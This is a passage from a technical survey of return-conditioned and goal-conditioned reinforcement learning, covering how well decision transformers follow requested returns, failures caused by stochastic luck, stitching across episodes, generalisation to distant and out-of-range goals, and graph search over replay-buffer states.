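Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, describe a typical test on simulated walking robots. They raise the requested return in steps of 100 from the bottom of the benchmark's scale to the top, run 30 episodes at each value, and plot the average return obtained against the return requested. If the agent always delivers the return requested, the plot is a diagonal line. The slope shows how much more return the agent obtains for each extra unit requested, so it is 1 on the diagonal and 0 for an agent that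 ignores the request. The curve may follow the diagonal over only part of the scale, and a higher request may produce a lower return.

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, show three runs of an agent in a simulated maze. Asked for returns of 10, 40 and 80, it earned 38, 47 and 80. Higher requests produced higher returns, but the return rose by only 0.3 for each extra point requested between 10 and 40, compared with 0.8 between 40 and 80. If more runs showed the same pattern, an operator could use this agent to get a high return but not a low one.

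A single summary number can hide such problems. The upside-down agent in LunarLander had a correlation of 0.98 between requested and obtained returns, but an agent that earned exactly half of every request would have a correlation of 1. Yang and Zhang instead report the root-mean-square error over the n requests,

M = √[(1/n) Σ (obtained − requested)²],

on a scale where an expert policy scores 100. If the requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an agent that always earns 50 has an error of about 29, which is a useful figure to compare results with.

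Sometimes nobody can run the agent, for example because it would recommend films to real customers. Wang (2026), in *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob*, tested what one can learn from records alone. A decision transformer predicted the genre of the next film in a user's history, with the sum of the user's next 20 ratings as the return. The share of crime films among the predictions rose by 24 percentage points when Wang changed all 20 returns in the input from a low value to a high one, but by only 2 points when Wang changed just the current return. The larger effect depends on an artificial history in which every step has the same return. Even a change in genre would not show that users got films they liked better. With only the current return changed, the average rating of correctly predicted films rose by 0.004 stars. On a second dataset, of anime ratings, the requested return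 had practically no effect on genres.

### Returns that came from luck

Suppose an agent makes one decision. A safe action always gives a return of 5. A gamble gives a return of 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, so it averages −8. The recorded agent chose each action half the time.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a formula for what an imitator learns from unlimited data:

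π(a|s,R) = β(a|s) · P(R|s,a) / P(R|s)

Here β(a|s) is how often the recorded agent chose action a in state s, and the fraction is the probability of return R after a, divided by its probability across all the recorded behaviour in s. When asked for 10, the imitator gambles with probability 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1, because every recorded episode that earned 10 was a gamble.

| Return requested | Action | Average return obtained |
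|---|---|---|
| −10 | Gamble | −8 |
| 5 | Safe | 5 |
| 10 | Gamble | −8 |

More data would not change these figures. *You Can't Count on Luck* likewise reports that, in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, a decision transformer did no better when trained on all five million recorded steps than on 5% of them.

The paper also proves that an imitator can reliably fulfil a request exactly when selecting the episodes that match it leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. A request for a return of 10 doesn't meet this condition, because only 10% of all recorded gambles pay off, but every gamble in the episodes that earned 10 does. The imitator therefore learns from episodes in which the gamble never fails.

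In this example the operator can get the best result by asking for 5, but choosing the right request doesn't always work. In the paper's own example, one action always returns 1, and another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so a request for 1 fits both. When asked for 1, an agent trained on random choices among three actions takes the worse of these two a third of the time and averages −0.17.

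Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case in which no requested return makes the agent reliably choose the better action. For example, a good action might return 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, with both returning 0 otherwise. If the agent that produced the training data chose the good action only 10% of the time, episodes that returned 1 are equally likely to contain either action (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). An agent trained on this data and asked for 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, whereas always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Asking for 0 makes it choose the bad action almost always, and the data contain no other returns.

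### Conditions for a good policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy comes close to the requested return under three conditions. The requested return must occur in at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes from every starting state. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that each move has its usual result except with probability ε. And the request must shrink by each reward received. If an episode lasts H steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with unlimited data

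average return requested − average return obtained ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

With H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the agent falls short of the requested return by at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only 1% of episodes earned the requested return (α = 0.01), the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the maximum return and therefore no guarantee. In a deterministic environment ε is 0, and asking for the best achievable return produces an optimal policy if that return occurs in the data.

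That condition can be very hard to meet. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic problem in which the better first action leads to a state where the recorded agent seldom took the rewarding action. Moderate returns are therefore more common in the data after the worse first action, so an agent asked for a moderate return favours that action. It favours the better one only when asked for a return above H/2, and for H = 20 fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion has a return that high. Temporal-difference learning needs only the individual moves to appear in its data, not a whole successful episode.

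Luck can also mislead an agent that keeps collecting its own data. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio et al., 2022) proves that repeated rounds of such training need not lead to the best policy, even with unlimited data. In the paper's example, which uses goals instead of returns, the agent has to reach one of two states in a single step. Each action leads to its own state with probability 0.6 and to the other one otherwise, so the best policy always picks the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. If training starts from this policy, 40% of the relabelled examples for each goal contain the wrong action. After imitating them, the agent picks the right action only 60% of the time. It then succeeds in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of attempts, barely better than chance, and further rounds don't improve this.

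The same group later studied why the method nevertheless does well in practice. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that behaviour is nearly optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic, as many benchmarks are. Around other environments, a slight change in the transition probabilities can abruptly change the agent's success at reaching goals. For unlimited rounds of training, they prove stability near deterministic environments only in two special cases or when each round mixes some random action into the policy. Their analysis covers finite environments and leaves out errors made by neural networks, so a designer can't use it to work out how close to deterministic a real robot has to be.

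### Taking luck out of the command

*You Can't Count on Luck* keeps the return as the command but replaces each episode's own return with an average. One network sorts episodes into groups, and a second tries to predict the next state from the current state, the action and the group. Training penalises groupings that improve these predictions, because such groupings carry information about luck. Each episode is then labelled with its group's average return, and a policy learns to imitate episodes with the label it is given. In the first gamble, the groups would be "safe", with an average of 5, and "gamble", with an average of −8, so no episode would be labelled 10 any more.

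In the simplified 2048, this agent won up to 81% of games, compared with 57% for the decision transformer and 70% for conservative Q-learning, the temporal-difference method from earlier comparisons. Its results were also closer to what was requested. However, the designer has to train a model of the environment, and the method may fail without a good one. The two networks have opposing objectives, which makes training sensitive to its settings, and different runs can produce different groups.

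Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that two very different behaviours can have the same average return, so the same command covers both. They replace the return with a learned code z that describes the rest of the episode. Training allows z to contain information about the agent's future actions, but not about rewards or next states beyond what the past already reveals. In their example, one action yields a return of 100 with probability 0.01, while another always yields 10. The code can record which action the agent took but not whether the return of 100 followed.

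An operator can't know what a given code z means, so the method also needs one network to propose codes and another to predict their average returns. At run time, a program samples many codes and gives the policy the one with the highest predicted return. This small search again takes place outside the policy.

### Agents that hardly respond

Agents also miss their targets in environments with little randomness, so luck can't explain every failure. Yang and Zhang found that decision transformers in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, behaved almost the same whatever return they were asked for.

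In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network for the reason agents miss the requested return. A transformer combines the items in its input using attention weights that add up to 1. In an agent trained on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot, the first layer gave most of the weight to states and very little to returns. The recordings contained a wide variety of returns, so a lack of variety is not the whole explanation. Tanaka and colleagues changed the network so that it processes returns separately and then has to combine them with every state and action. In their tests, this reduced the average gap between requested and obtained returns by 55% on simulated robots and 34% on Atari games.

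*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that the history of earlier returns is unnecessary and makes performance worse. It gives the network only the current return.

Yang and Zhang change the training objective. They first train an action-value function Q. During training of the policy, a program adds a random amount δ to the requested returns and compares the action a′ that the policy now outputs with its original action a. If δ is positive, a′ should be worth at least as much as a, and if δ is negative, at most as much. When the order is wrong, the program adds a penalty:

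penalty = |Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)| if δ and Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a) have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise.

The policy minimises its imitation error plus a multiple of this penalty, while Q continues to learn. The table gives the root-mean-square error M on two HalfCheetah datasets and the average over nine robot datasets. The last column is the average score when the agents aim for a high return.

| Agent | M, medium data | M, medium and expert data | M, nine datasets | Score |
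|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 29.2 | 19.8 | 21.4 | 76 |
| Tanaka and colleagues' version | 25.2 | 17.6 | 18.6 | incomplete |
| QT, a version that also maximises Q | 28.1 | 21.2 | 34.2 | 90 |
| Yang and Zhang's version | 12.4 | 1.2 | 9.0 | 95 |

On the medium data, the decision transformer's error is about the same as that of an agent that always earned 50. QT scores much higher than the decision transformer but is worse at following requests, because maximising Q pushes it towards the best actions whatever return the operator requests. Tanaka and colleagues' version improves on the decision transformer less here than in their own tests, which used other tasks and only seven requests per dataset. On a third HalfCheetah dataset, its error was 50, higher than the ordinary decision transformer's 31.

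Most of Yang and Zhang's improvement comes from the penalty. Adding it to an ordinary decision transformer reduced the average error from 21.4 to 12.8, and a small change to the network reduced the error further, to about 9. The penalty only enforces the right order, so the agent still has to learn the amounts by imitation. With a stricter objective that also rewarded widening gaps that already had the right sign, the agents for two of three robots collapsed.

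The penalty requires a value function, Q, which return-conditioned training was meant to avoid. Training took 6 hours 22 minutes instead of 4 hours 36 minutes. The penalty depends on Q ranking actions correctly. The rank correlation between predicted and obtained returns was 0.94 on one walking robot but only 0.26 in an ant maze, where rewards come only at the goal.

### Choosing a request the agent can meet

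If the requested return is higher than any in the data, no episodes match it, so the network has to extrapolate. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a target that is too high may take the network outside its data, while one that is too low may lead the agent to imitate mediocre episodes.

A request can be below the highest recorded return and still be infeasible. Pei and colleagues call a request feasible in a given situation if some action there has an expected return equal to it or arbitrarily close to it. In the first gamble, the only feasible requests are 5 and −8. Neither 10, which appears in the data, nor 0, which lies between −8 and 5, is feasible.

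Their own agent checks its actions before taking them. It samples several requests near the operator's request g, generates an action for each, and takes the one whose estimated value is closest to g. The error of a single decision is then at most

ρ + 2ε,

where ρ is the distance from g to the nearest true value among the candidates, and ε is now the largest error in the estimates. If g is higher than all the estimates, the agent takes the action with the highest one, which is a sensible response to an impossible request. On three robot datasets, this check reduced the average error from 26 to 16, from 13 to 10 and from 29 to 12. A decision took 0.013 seconds, compared with 0.010 for a decision transformer. But the check can only choose among the candidates it gets. If every request near 10 produces the gamble, it can't choose the safe action.

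In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) let a program choose the request. At every step, it requests the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state, instead of subtracting the last reward from the previous request. Suppose two recorded episodes pass through the same states. One earns 10 and then 1, the other 2 and then 8. Under both rules, the first request is 11 and the agent earns 10. The second request is 1 under the usual rule, for a total of 11, and 8 under the new rule, for a total of 18, which is more than either episode earned.

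Liu and colleagues prove that, with exact knowledge of these highest returns, the new rule does at least as well as any request that follows the subtraction rule. In practice, a second network has to estimate these returns. The guarantee seems to hold only where luck matters little, because in the first gamble the program would set the request to 10 and average −8, while a fixed request of 5 earns 5. The operator also gives up control of the request, since the program always sets it to the maximum. The operator could instead choose the request and use the second network's estimate as an upper limit.

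If trial runs are possible and the sweep gives a steadily rising curve, the operator can read off which request produces the desired return, even if the curve lies off the diagonal. Yang and Zhang did something similar to make their HalfCheetah agent run at chosen speeds. They tried 40 requests each for the lowest and highest speeds and interpolated between the best ones. This worked far better for their agent than for the ordinary decision transformer, whose response to requests was too irregular.

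### What a flat curve means

If the curve is flat over returns the agent could achieve, the operator can't retarget the agent through this input, and the agent's aim is set by its weights. This result applies only to the agent and range of requests tested. The same kind of decision transformer barely responded to requests in HalfCheetah but followed them better on a hopping robot. A curve that flattens above the highest achievable return does not indicate a fault.

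The operator should also look at the actions, because behaviour can change even when the curve is flat. In the maze, a walk to e1 and a much longer walk to a5 can both earn 0.6. The gambling agent's action changes with the request, so it passes the first check, but it fails the second because it earns less when asked for more.

A diagonal curve shows that the agent is retargetable over the tested range, but not that it searches. For example, the four-row behaviour function only uses lookup, yet it delivers exactly the return requested for every return it lists.

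## Testing the policy on goals it was not trained for

The third of the five checks is whether a policy still follows commands when the goal is new. A goal can be new in several ways, and a policy may handle one kind of new goal well and fail completely at another, so a tester needs separate held-out goals for each kind.

| New goal | What training included | Test in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Other goals all around it | Go to d4, after training on every other cell as a goal |
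| Unpaired | Both the start and the goal, but never in the same episode | Go from a1 to e1, when every recorded walk began or ended at c1 |
| Distant | Only starts and goals that are close together | Go from a1 to e5, eight moves away, after training on walks of two moves |
| Out of range | Goals on one side only | Go to column e, after training on goals in columns a to c |

These kinds overlap. A distant goal is usually unpaired too, because no short training episode includes both the start and the goal, but an unpaired goal may be only two moves away. In Schaul and colleagues' experiments, the random half of the lava room mostly tested near goals, while the fourth room, where the agent did much worse, was closer to an out-of-range test. New formulas resemble unpaired goals because their parts are familiar and only the combination is new.

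### A path that no episode follows

*Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-state example to show why unpaired goals are hard for imitation. One agent always goes right, from state 1 through 3 to 4, and another always goes up, from 2 through 3 to 5. With hindsight relabelling, their episodes give the following training examples.

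| State | Goal | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 or 4 | Right |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | Up |
| 3 | 4 | Right |
| 3 | 5 | Up |

Suppose an operator puts the agent in state 2 and gives it state 4 as the goal. The data contain a path from 2 to 4, up to 3 and then right, but the table has no row for state 2 with goal 4. The network has to generalize from the other rows. The rules "in state 2, go up" and "for goal 4, go right" both fit all the examples, but only the first leads to state 4.

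Ghugare and colleagues trained ten decision transformers that differed only in their random seeds on a five-state problem of this kind. Three reached the unpaired goal, but they went up from the starting state whatever the goal was. The other seven failed, going right whenever they received that goal, whatever state they were in. The researchers then varied the recorded behaviour so that the correct action in the starting state depended on the goal, and all ten networks failed. In a similar seven-state problem, the number of successes fell from ten to none. An agent can therefore pass a test on unpaired goals by ignoring its goal, so the tester should also change the goal and check whether the action changes.

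More data from the same two agents would not help, because neither ever goes from 2 to 4. The usual guarantees for supervised learning cover test cases from the same distribution as the training examples, and the pair of 2 and 4 has probability zero in that distribution.

To state this generally, Ghugare and colleagues consider the policy one would get by imitating all the recorded agents together, without a goal. At 3 this averaged policy goes up or right with equal probability, so from 2 it reaches 4 half the time. It visits each state as often as the two agents do between them, but it connects pairs of states that neither of them connects. The measure of interest is

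gap = success on pairs that the averaged policy connects − success on pairs that a single agent connects.

They call success on the additional pairs *combinatorial generalisation* and propose it as a precise meaning for *stitching*. Researchers also use "stitching" to mean finding short routes that are rare in the data, or repeatedly improving on the policy that collected the data. An algorithm can have one of these abilities without the others.

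Temporal-difference learning can fill the missing row. Let the reward be 1 for entering state 4, with γ = 0.9. The recorded move from 3 to 4 gives "right" a value of 1 in state 3. The recorded move from 2 to 3 then gives "up" a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in state 2, although the two moves come from different episodes. But the training program has to apply goal 4 to the move from 2 to 3, whose episode ended at 5. If it relabels moves only with later states from the same episode, it never computes the value of 0.9.

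### Relabelling across episodes

The D4RL mazes, an earlier benchmark, were meant to test stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test pairs of start and goal occurred together in the training data. This may explain why the small goal-conditioned network in *RvS* did so well in the ant mazes. Ghugare and colleagues collected new data in the same mazes, confining each recorded agent to its own region with a small overlap between regions, and then tested pairs whose start and goal were in different regions. The *RvS* network and a goal-conditioned decision transformer both struggled. Increasing the transformer's training data tenfold, to 10 million steps, hardly helped, and adding layers had no effect.

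Their remedy, *temporal data augmentation*, takes a few additional lines of code:

1. Group the recorded states into clusters of nearby states.
2. Draw a state, the action taken there, and a goal from later in the same episode.
3. With probability one half, pick another state from the goal's cluster, and replace the goal with a state from later in that other state's episode.
4. Train the network to imitate the original action for the resulting goal.

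In the five-state example, suppose the program draws state 2, the action "up" and goal 3. State 3 also occurs in the other episode, where state 4 follows it, so the program can replace the goal with 4. This produces the missing row, which has "up" as the action from state 2 for goal 4.

Ghugare and colleagues tried this in ten environments, and it raised success rates by a factor of up to 2.5. With exact states as input, both kinds of network improved in five of six mazes. With images, the *RvS* network improved on all four tasks and the transformer on three. In one of the image tasks, the commands were returns. Each recorded agent had collected one of two keys and earned 1, and in the test they commanded a return of 2, which required collecting both.

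The method relies on nearby states being easy to reach from each other, which walls can prevent. In the twenty-cell maze, b2 and d2 are only two cells apart, so a program that groups cells by position might put them in one cluster. It could then take a step north from b1 to b2, swap b2 for d2, and choose e2 as the new goal. The network would learn to go north from b1 to reach e2, when the right move is east. *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) points out that augmented goals may even be unreachable.

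Lei and colleagues keep the goals and add a second command, the probability P of reaching the goal, so that the policy becomes π(a|s,g,P). At run time, the program sets P to the highest value that the data support. In the five-state example, "up" from 2 leads to 4 with probability one half under the averaged policy, so setting P to one half should produce "up". The method outperformed earlier imitation methods with goal augmentation on Ghugare and colleagues' datasets. However, an estimator trained only on later states from the same episode has no example of 4 following 2, so it must generalise to estimate one half.

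Clustering also joins only two episodes at a time. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) replaces clustering with a generative model that takes a state and an action and outputs a state the agent might be in a random number of steps later. The model's training target is the next recorded state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a sample from its own prediction at that next state, so its predictions can pass through any number of episodes. The policy still learns by imitation, but some of its goals come from the model. Average success on unpaired goals rose from 31% to 79% in mazes, from 29% to 56% on tasks with images, and from 13% to 52% on robot manipulation. Training the model by temporal differences, which joins the episodes, was crucial.

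### Moving boxes on a grid

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, question whether stitching requires temporal-difference learning. In the five-state example, both episodes pass through state 3. In larger problems, episodes seldom share a state, because paths are less likely to cross when there are more dimensions to move in. When they share no state, a value can pass from one episode to another only if the network gives similar states similar values, so temporal-difference learning also depends on generalisation.

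The test environment is a square grid without walls. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a box and put it down, and its goal is an arrangement of boxes. Every action can be undone, and a program can tell exactly whether a state has occurred before. Three boxes on a 4 × 4 grid have 560 possible arrangements, and eight boxes on a 5 × 5 grid have more than a million.

The training and test tasks differ in one of two ways:

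- *Quarters*: In training, all boxes start in one quarter of the grid and have to go to an adjacent quarter. In the test, they have to go to the diagonally opposite quarter. The agent could do this in two familiar stages.
- *Few-to-Many*: In training, some boxes are already in place and the agent has to move the rest. In the test, it has to move all of them.

The researchers compared five agents. Four were temporal-difference and *Monte Carlo* versions of two methods, DQN, which is a form of Q-learning, and C-learning, which trains a classifier to predict future states. Monte Carlo learning trains the critic on what happened later in the episode rather than on the critic's own estimates. The contrastive agent from the earlier section on value functions, also a Monte Carlo method, was the fifth. All five chose actions directly from the critic's scores, with some randomness, and each collected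 500 million steps of its own experience.

In Quarters, on a 6 × 6 grid, DQN with temporal differences was nearly perfect in training and test with one box. The Monte Carlo versions of the other two methods did much worse in the test than in training, even with one box. With more boxes, only DQN had any real success in the test, and it too fell to 0% with four boxes. The agent often failed by carrying one box straight to the final quarter while others were still on the way. This produced arrangements that had never occurred in training, for which the critic's scores were unreliable.

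Few-to-Many avoids this problem, because the agent can complete the test without leaving familiar states. The contrastive agent was trained to move three of four boxes, and it still did well when it had to move all four. In another experiment on a 5 × 5 grid, agents trained to move two of three boxes had to move all three. Four of the five agents did almost as well in the test as in training. The fifth, the Monte Carlo version of DQN, did poorly, probably because it explored too little.

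Bortkiewicz and colleagues then replaced the critic's two layers of 256 units with eight layers of 1,024, which gave it more than a hundred times as many connections between hidden layers. Success in the test rose for both temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning, and the gap between training and test shrank. The contrastive agent, Monte Carlo DQN and temporal-difference C-learning gained most. The size of the critic made considerably more difference than the kind of learning.

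That comparison comes only from Few-to-Many. In Quarters, the choice of learning method mattered a great deal with small critics, and the researchers did not test whether a larger critic would prevent the failure with four boxes. The large critic also added shortcut connections between layers, so its size may not account for the whole gain. A later version of the paper, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, concludes more cautiously that temporal-difference methods stitch slightly better and that their advantage narrows as networks grow.

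### Why the two results can both hold

Ghugare and colleagues found that larger networks did not help with stitching, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that they helped a lot. The first group tested imitation policies trained on fixed data, and the second tested agents that trained critics on data they collected themselves. Either the training method or the source of the data could explain the different results.

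An agent that acts during training can do things outside the tasks its designer sets. In Few-to-Many, it may move the box that was already in place. If it also moves the other two, relabelling could turn the episode into an example of moving all three. In Ghugare and colleagues' data, by contrast, no recorded agent crosses from its own region into another's, and the learner can't try this itself.

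A critic also generalises differently from an imitator, because it only has to rank the right action above the others, while an imitator has to produce an action for a state-goal pair it has never seen. Even so, Monte Carlo training does not require stitching. If a contrastive critic fitted the five-state data perfectly, it would give "up" from 2 the lowest possible score for goal 4, because 4 never follows 2 in any episode. Its success on unpaired goals must therefore come from fitting the data inexactly. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the embeddings implicitly join pieces of different episodes, perhaps because a representation in which familiar pieces combine is a simpler model of the data.

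Results on fixed data suggest that having a critic is not enough for stitching. *MSPR* reports scores on OGBench datasets whose episodes are short fragments, none of which reaches a test goal alone. With exact states as input, imitation averaged 32, the contrastive agent 30, the temporal-difference method GCIVL 44, and quasimetric learning 52. HIQL, which first chooses a subgoal, averaged 87. A designer with a fixed dataset should therefore not count on a contrastive critic to stitch, though nobody has yet repeated the box experiment with fixed data to separate the possible causes.

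### Distant goals and planning invariance

Long episodes are hard to collect, so it would be useful if a policy trained on nearby goals could also reach distant ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) calls this *horizon generalisation*. In the strict sense, a policy has this property if being optimal for all start-goal pairs less than some distance c apart implies being optimal for all start-goal pairs.

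They link it to *planning invariance*. Suppose a planner suggests a waypoint w on the way from s to g. A policy is invariant to this planner if it takes the same action for the waypoint as for the goal:

π(a|s,g) = π(a|s,w)

For example, c1 is on the shortest route from a1 to e2, and an invariant policy goes east from a1 whether the operator enters c1 or e2.

If a policy is invariant to a planner that finds waypoints on shortest paths, it can learn to reach distant goals from short walks alone. Suppose the maze agent acts optimally for all goals up to two moves away. Any goal four moves away has a waypoint two moves away. The agent already takes the right action for that waypoint and, by invariance, takes the same action for the goal. The same argument extends from four moves to eight, the greatest distance in the maze. Myers and colleagues prove that a policy which minimises a quasimetric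 distance can have this property. The proof requires the policy to be optimal for nearby goals everywhere, so it covers new pairs of familiar states but not new states.

Real policies make errors that accumulate with each doubling. Myers and colleagues therefore measure η, the share of its success rate that a policy keeps when the goal is twice as far away. On a goal eight times as far away, a policy with η = 0.8 keeps about half its success rate, and one with η = 0.5 keeps an eighth. They also add up the success rates over all distances, in units of the distance at which the policy is still perfect. In the worst case this gives

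reach = 1 + η/(1 − 2η) if η < 0.5,

and infinity otherwise. At η = 0.1 the reach is 1.125, barely more than without any generalisation. An infinite reach sounds better than it is, since the sum can grow without limit while success on any particular distant goal is tiny.

To test both properties, researchers measure a policy's success on increasingly distant goals, then repeat the test with a planner supplying waypoints. An invariant policy should gain nothing from the planner. In a small maze, Myers and colleagues recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps, which connected only 14% of cell pairs. An agent that used the average distances from these walks did worse on distant goals. Adding path relaxation, which Kaelbling used to shorten distance estimates, made the agent nearly perfect at every distance. With neural networks, a contrastive agent with a quasimetric critic had an η of about 0.8,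 compared with about 0.5 for contrastive agents that used straight-line distance between embeddings. Policies that gained less from the planner also kept more of their success on distant goals.

A policy that acts at random is perfectly invariant, because its actions don't depend on the goal, but it seldom reaches even a nearby goal. A tester therefore has to check success on nearby goals as well as the gain from planning.

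Myers and colleagues also trained a simulated ant on goals at most 10 metres away. Every method succeeded less often on goals farther away, and the size of the drop depended on both the learning algorithm and the form of the critic. In a winding ant maze and with a simulated humanoid, a quasimetric critic again generalised better than the usual one. But in the box-moving environment, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that a quasimetric critic reduced success and widened the gap between training and test. They suspect that the critic didn't need to represent distances that differ by direction, because every path between two arrangements of boxes takes as long in reverse. This can't be the whole explanation, since moves in Myers and colleagues' small maze are just as reversible and the quasimetric critic helped there.

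A designer might instead include distant goals in training, but *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that imitation policies became worse at reaching nearby goals when trained on more distant relabelled ones. Reinforcement learning policies declined less, by an amount that depended on their objective. Mixing in unrelated states as goals made every algorithm worse, which is a problem for temporal-difference learning because it needs goals from other episodes to stitch. Policies could still do well if training included some distant goals but favoured nearby ones. The test set should therefore include nearby goals even if the designer mainly cares about distant ones.

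Success on distant goals does not show that a policy searches. A planning-invariant policy acts as if it had a planner, but in the small maze, path relaxation had already combined the short distances before the agent moved, so the agent only looked up the results.

### Goals beyond the trained range

All the methods so far assume that the goal is familiar. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) addresses goals outside the range of the demonstrations. For example, a robot that learned to push a cube to positions up to 30 cm to the right of a line might then have to push it to the left. The method rewrites such a goal as a new combination of familiar parts.

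Suppose the new goal is 20 cm to the left, at −20. The program retrieves a recorded example, the *anchor*, with its goal at +10. The difference between the two goals is −30. This difference is familiar from training, where the program compared examples with goals at 0 and +30. Neither the anchor nor the difference is new, only their combination. The network processes them separately and multiplies the results:

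prediction = f(difference) · g(anchor)

The difference also covers the camera images and the robot's position, as features from a pretrained vision network. A learned scoring rule chooses anchors from a similar stage of the task. The product predicts how to turn random numbers step by step into a movement, a technique called *flow matching*. This lets the policy represent several good ways of doing a task, which simpler methods would average.

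Jung and colleagues compared it with an ordinary flow policy and with bilinear transduction, an earlier method that also uses anchors and differences but predicts a single movement. The table shows average success rates in per cent, with camera images as input.

| Test | Ordinary flow policy | Bilinear transduction | Bilinear flow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, trained range | 91 | 96 | 97 |
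| Simulation, outside it | 30 | 58 | 79 |
| Real robot, trained range | 85 | 100 | 97 |
| Real robot, outside it | 18 | 39 | 50 |

Tests within the trained range would have missed most of these differences. The simulation average also combines widely varying results, from 48% for stacking cubes to 100% for the easiest pushing task. Success at moving a ball to out-of-range goals fell from 99% to 54% when an object's starting position varied instead of staying fixed.

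The real robot had to place a mug on a plate and insert a pipette into a test tube. For the pipette, the demonstrations covered 10 of the 32 holes in a rack, and the test used the other 22. The ordinary policy often failed to grasp the object, even though only the goal had changed from training. An unfamiliar goal can therefore disrupt parts of a task that don't depend on the goal. The robot results come from one trained network per method, so they are less certain than the simulation results, which come from three.

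A larger network did not solve this problem by itself. Replacing a simple network with a transformer raised the bilinear policy's out-of-range success from 59% to 69% but lowered the ordinary policy's from 30% to 20%. Scale helped the box-moving agents, whose test goals combined familiar states, but it does not ensure that an ordinary network will act correctly on goals outside the range of its training data.

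Jung and colleagues prove that the bilinear policy's error outside the trained range is at most a constant times its training error. The proof assumes that the product form fits the problem and that the differences at test time resemble those from training. Both assumptions suggest checks a designer can run before deployment. Prediction error on held-out demonstrations helped predict which trained version of the bilinear policy would extrapolate best, but it did not help for the ordinary policy. The designer can also measure how well the training data cover the difference a new goal requires. If the trained goals span 30 cm, no difference between them exceeds 30 cm, so the data support extrapolating at most another 30 cm on either side. All the simulated tests stayed within such a limit. With the mug, failures became more common as the plate moved farther from the trained range.

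The method also needs goals that a program can subtract from one another, such as positions or angles. Jung and colleagues leave goals given as images or sentences to future work. The program compares candidates at run time, but these candidates are recorded examples rather than plans, so the policy fails the fourth check even where it passes the third.

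## Adding a planner over learned distances and subgoals

If a policy reaches nearby goals but not distant ones, a designer can add a search without changing the policy's weights. The search divides the route into short stretches, which the policy covers one at a time. Because the designer wrote the search, nobody has to establish that it exists, and running the same policy with and without it shows how much it adds.

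### Shortest paths between stored states

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, take the planner's distances from the policy's own value function. Their agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, without discounting. The value of a state is then minus the number of steps to the goal, so d(s,g) = −V(s,g). After training, the algorithm works as follows:

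1. Draw about 1,000 states from the agent's memory of past experience (the replay buffer) and make each one a node in a graph.
2. Compute d from every node to every other node, and keep an edge only if its length is below a limit.
3. Add the current state and the goal as nodes, with edges under the same limit.
4. Find the shortest path to the goal with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for graphs.
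5. Give the policy the first waypoint on this path as its goal. If the goal is within the limit and no farther away than the waypoint, give it the goal instead.
6. After each action, go back to step 3.

If there is no path, the policy receives the original goal, as it would without a planner.

Suppose the maze agent is at b2 and has to reach e2, on the other side of the wall cell c2. The value function is accurate over short distances, but it estimates that e2 is only three steps from b2, the straight-line distance, and that the open cells next to b2 are farther from e2. An agent that heads directly for e2 therefore pushes east against the wall. Now suppose the graph also contains c1 and d2, and the limit is 3.

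| Edge | Estimated steps | True steps | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b2 to e2 | 3 | 5 | No |
| b2 to d2 | 4 | 4 | No |
| b2 to c1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| c1 to e2 | 3 | 3 | No |
| c1 to d2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| d2 to e2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The three remaining edges form a path of five steps through c1 and d2. The planner gives the policy c1 as its goal, and the policy correctly steps south. Without the limit, Dijkstra's algorithm would have chosen the direct edge, because 3 is less than 5.

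This agent passes the fourth check because the program compares routes at run time. It also passes the fifth, because the goal is a single node and the distances between stored states are the same for every goal. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) complicates the fifth check by extending such planners with edges that depend on the goal.

However, the graph stores only distances. If someone blocked the doorway at c1, those distances would stay the same and the planner would still send the agent there. An operator could delete c1, but would also have to find every other edge whose route goes through the doorway, and the graph doesn't store routes.

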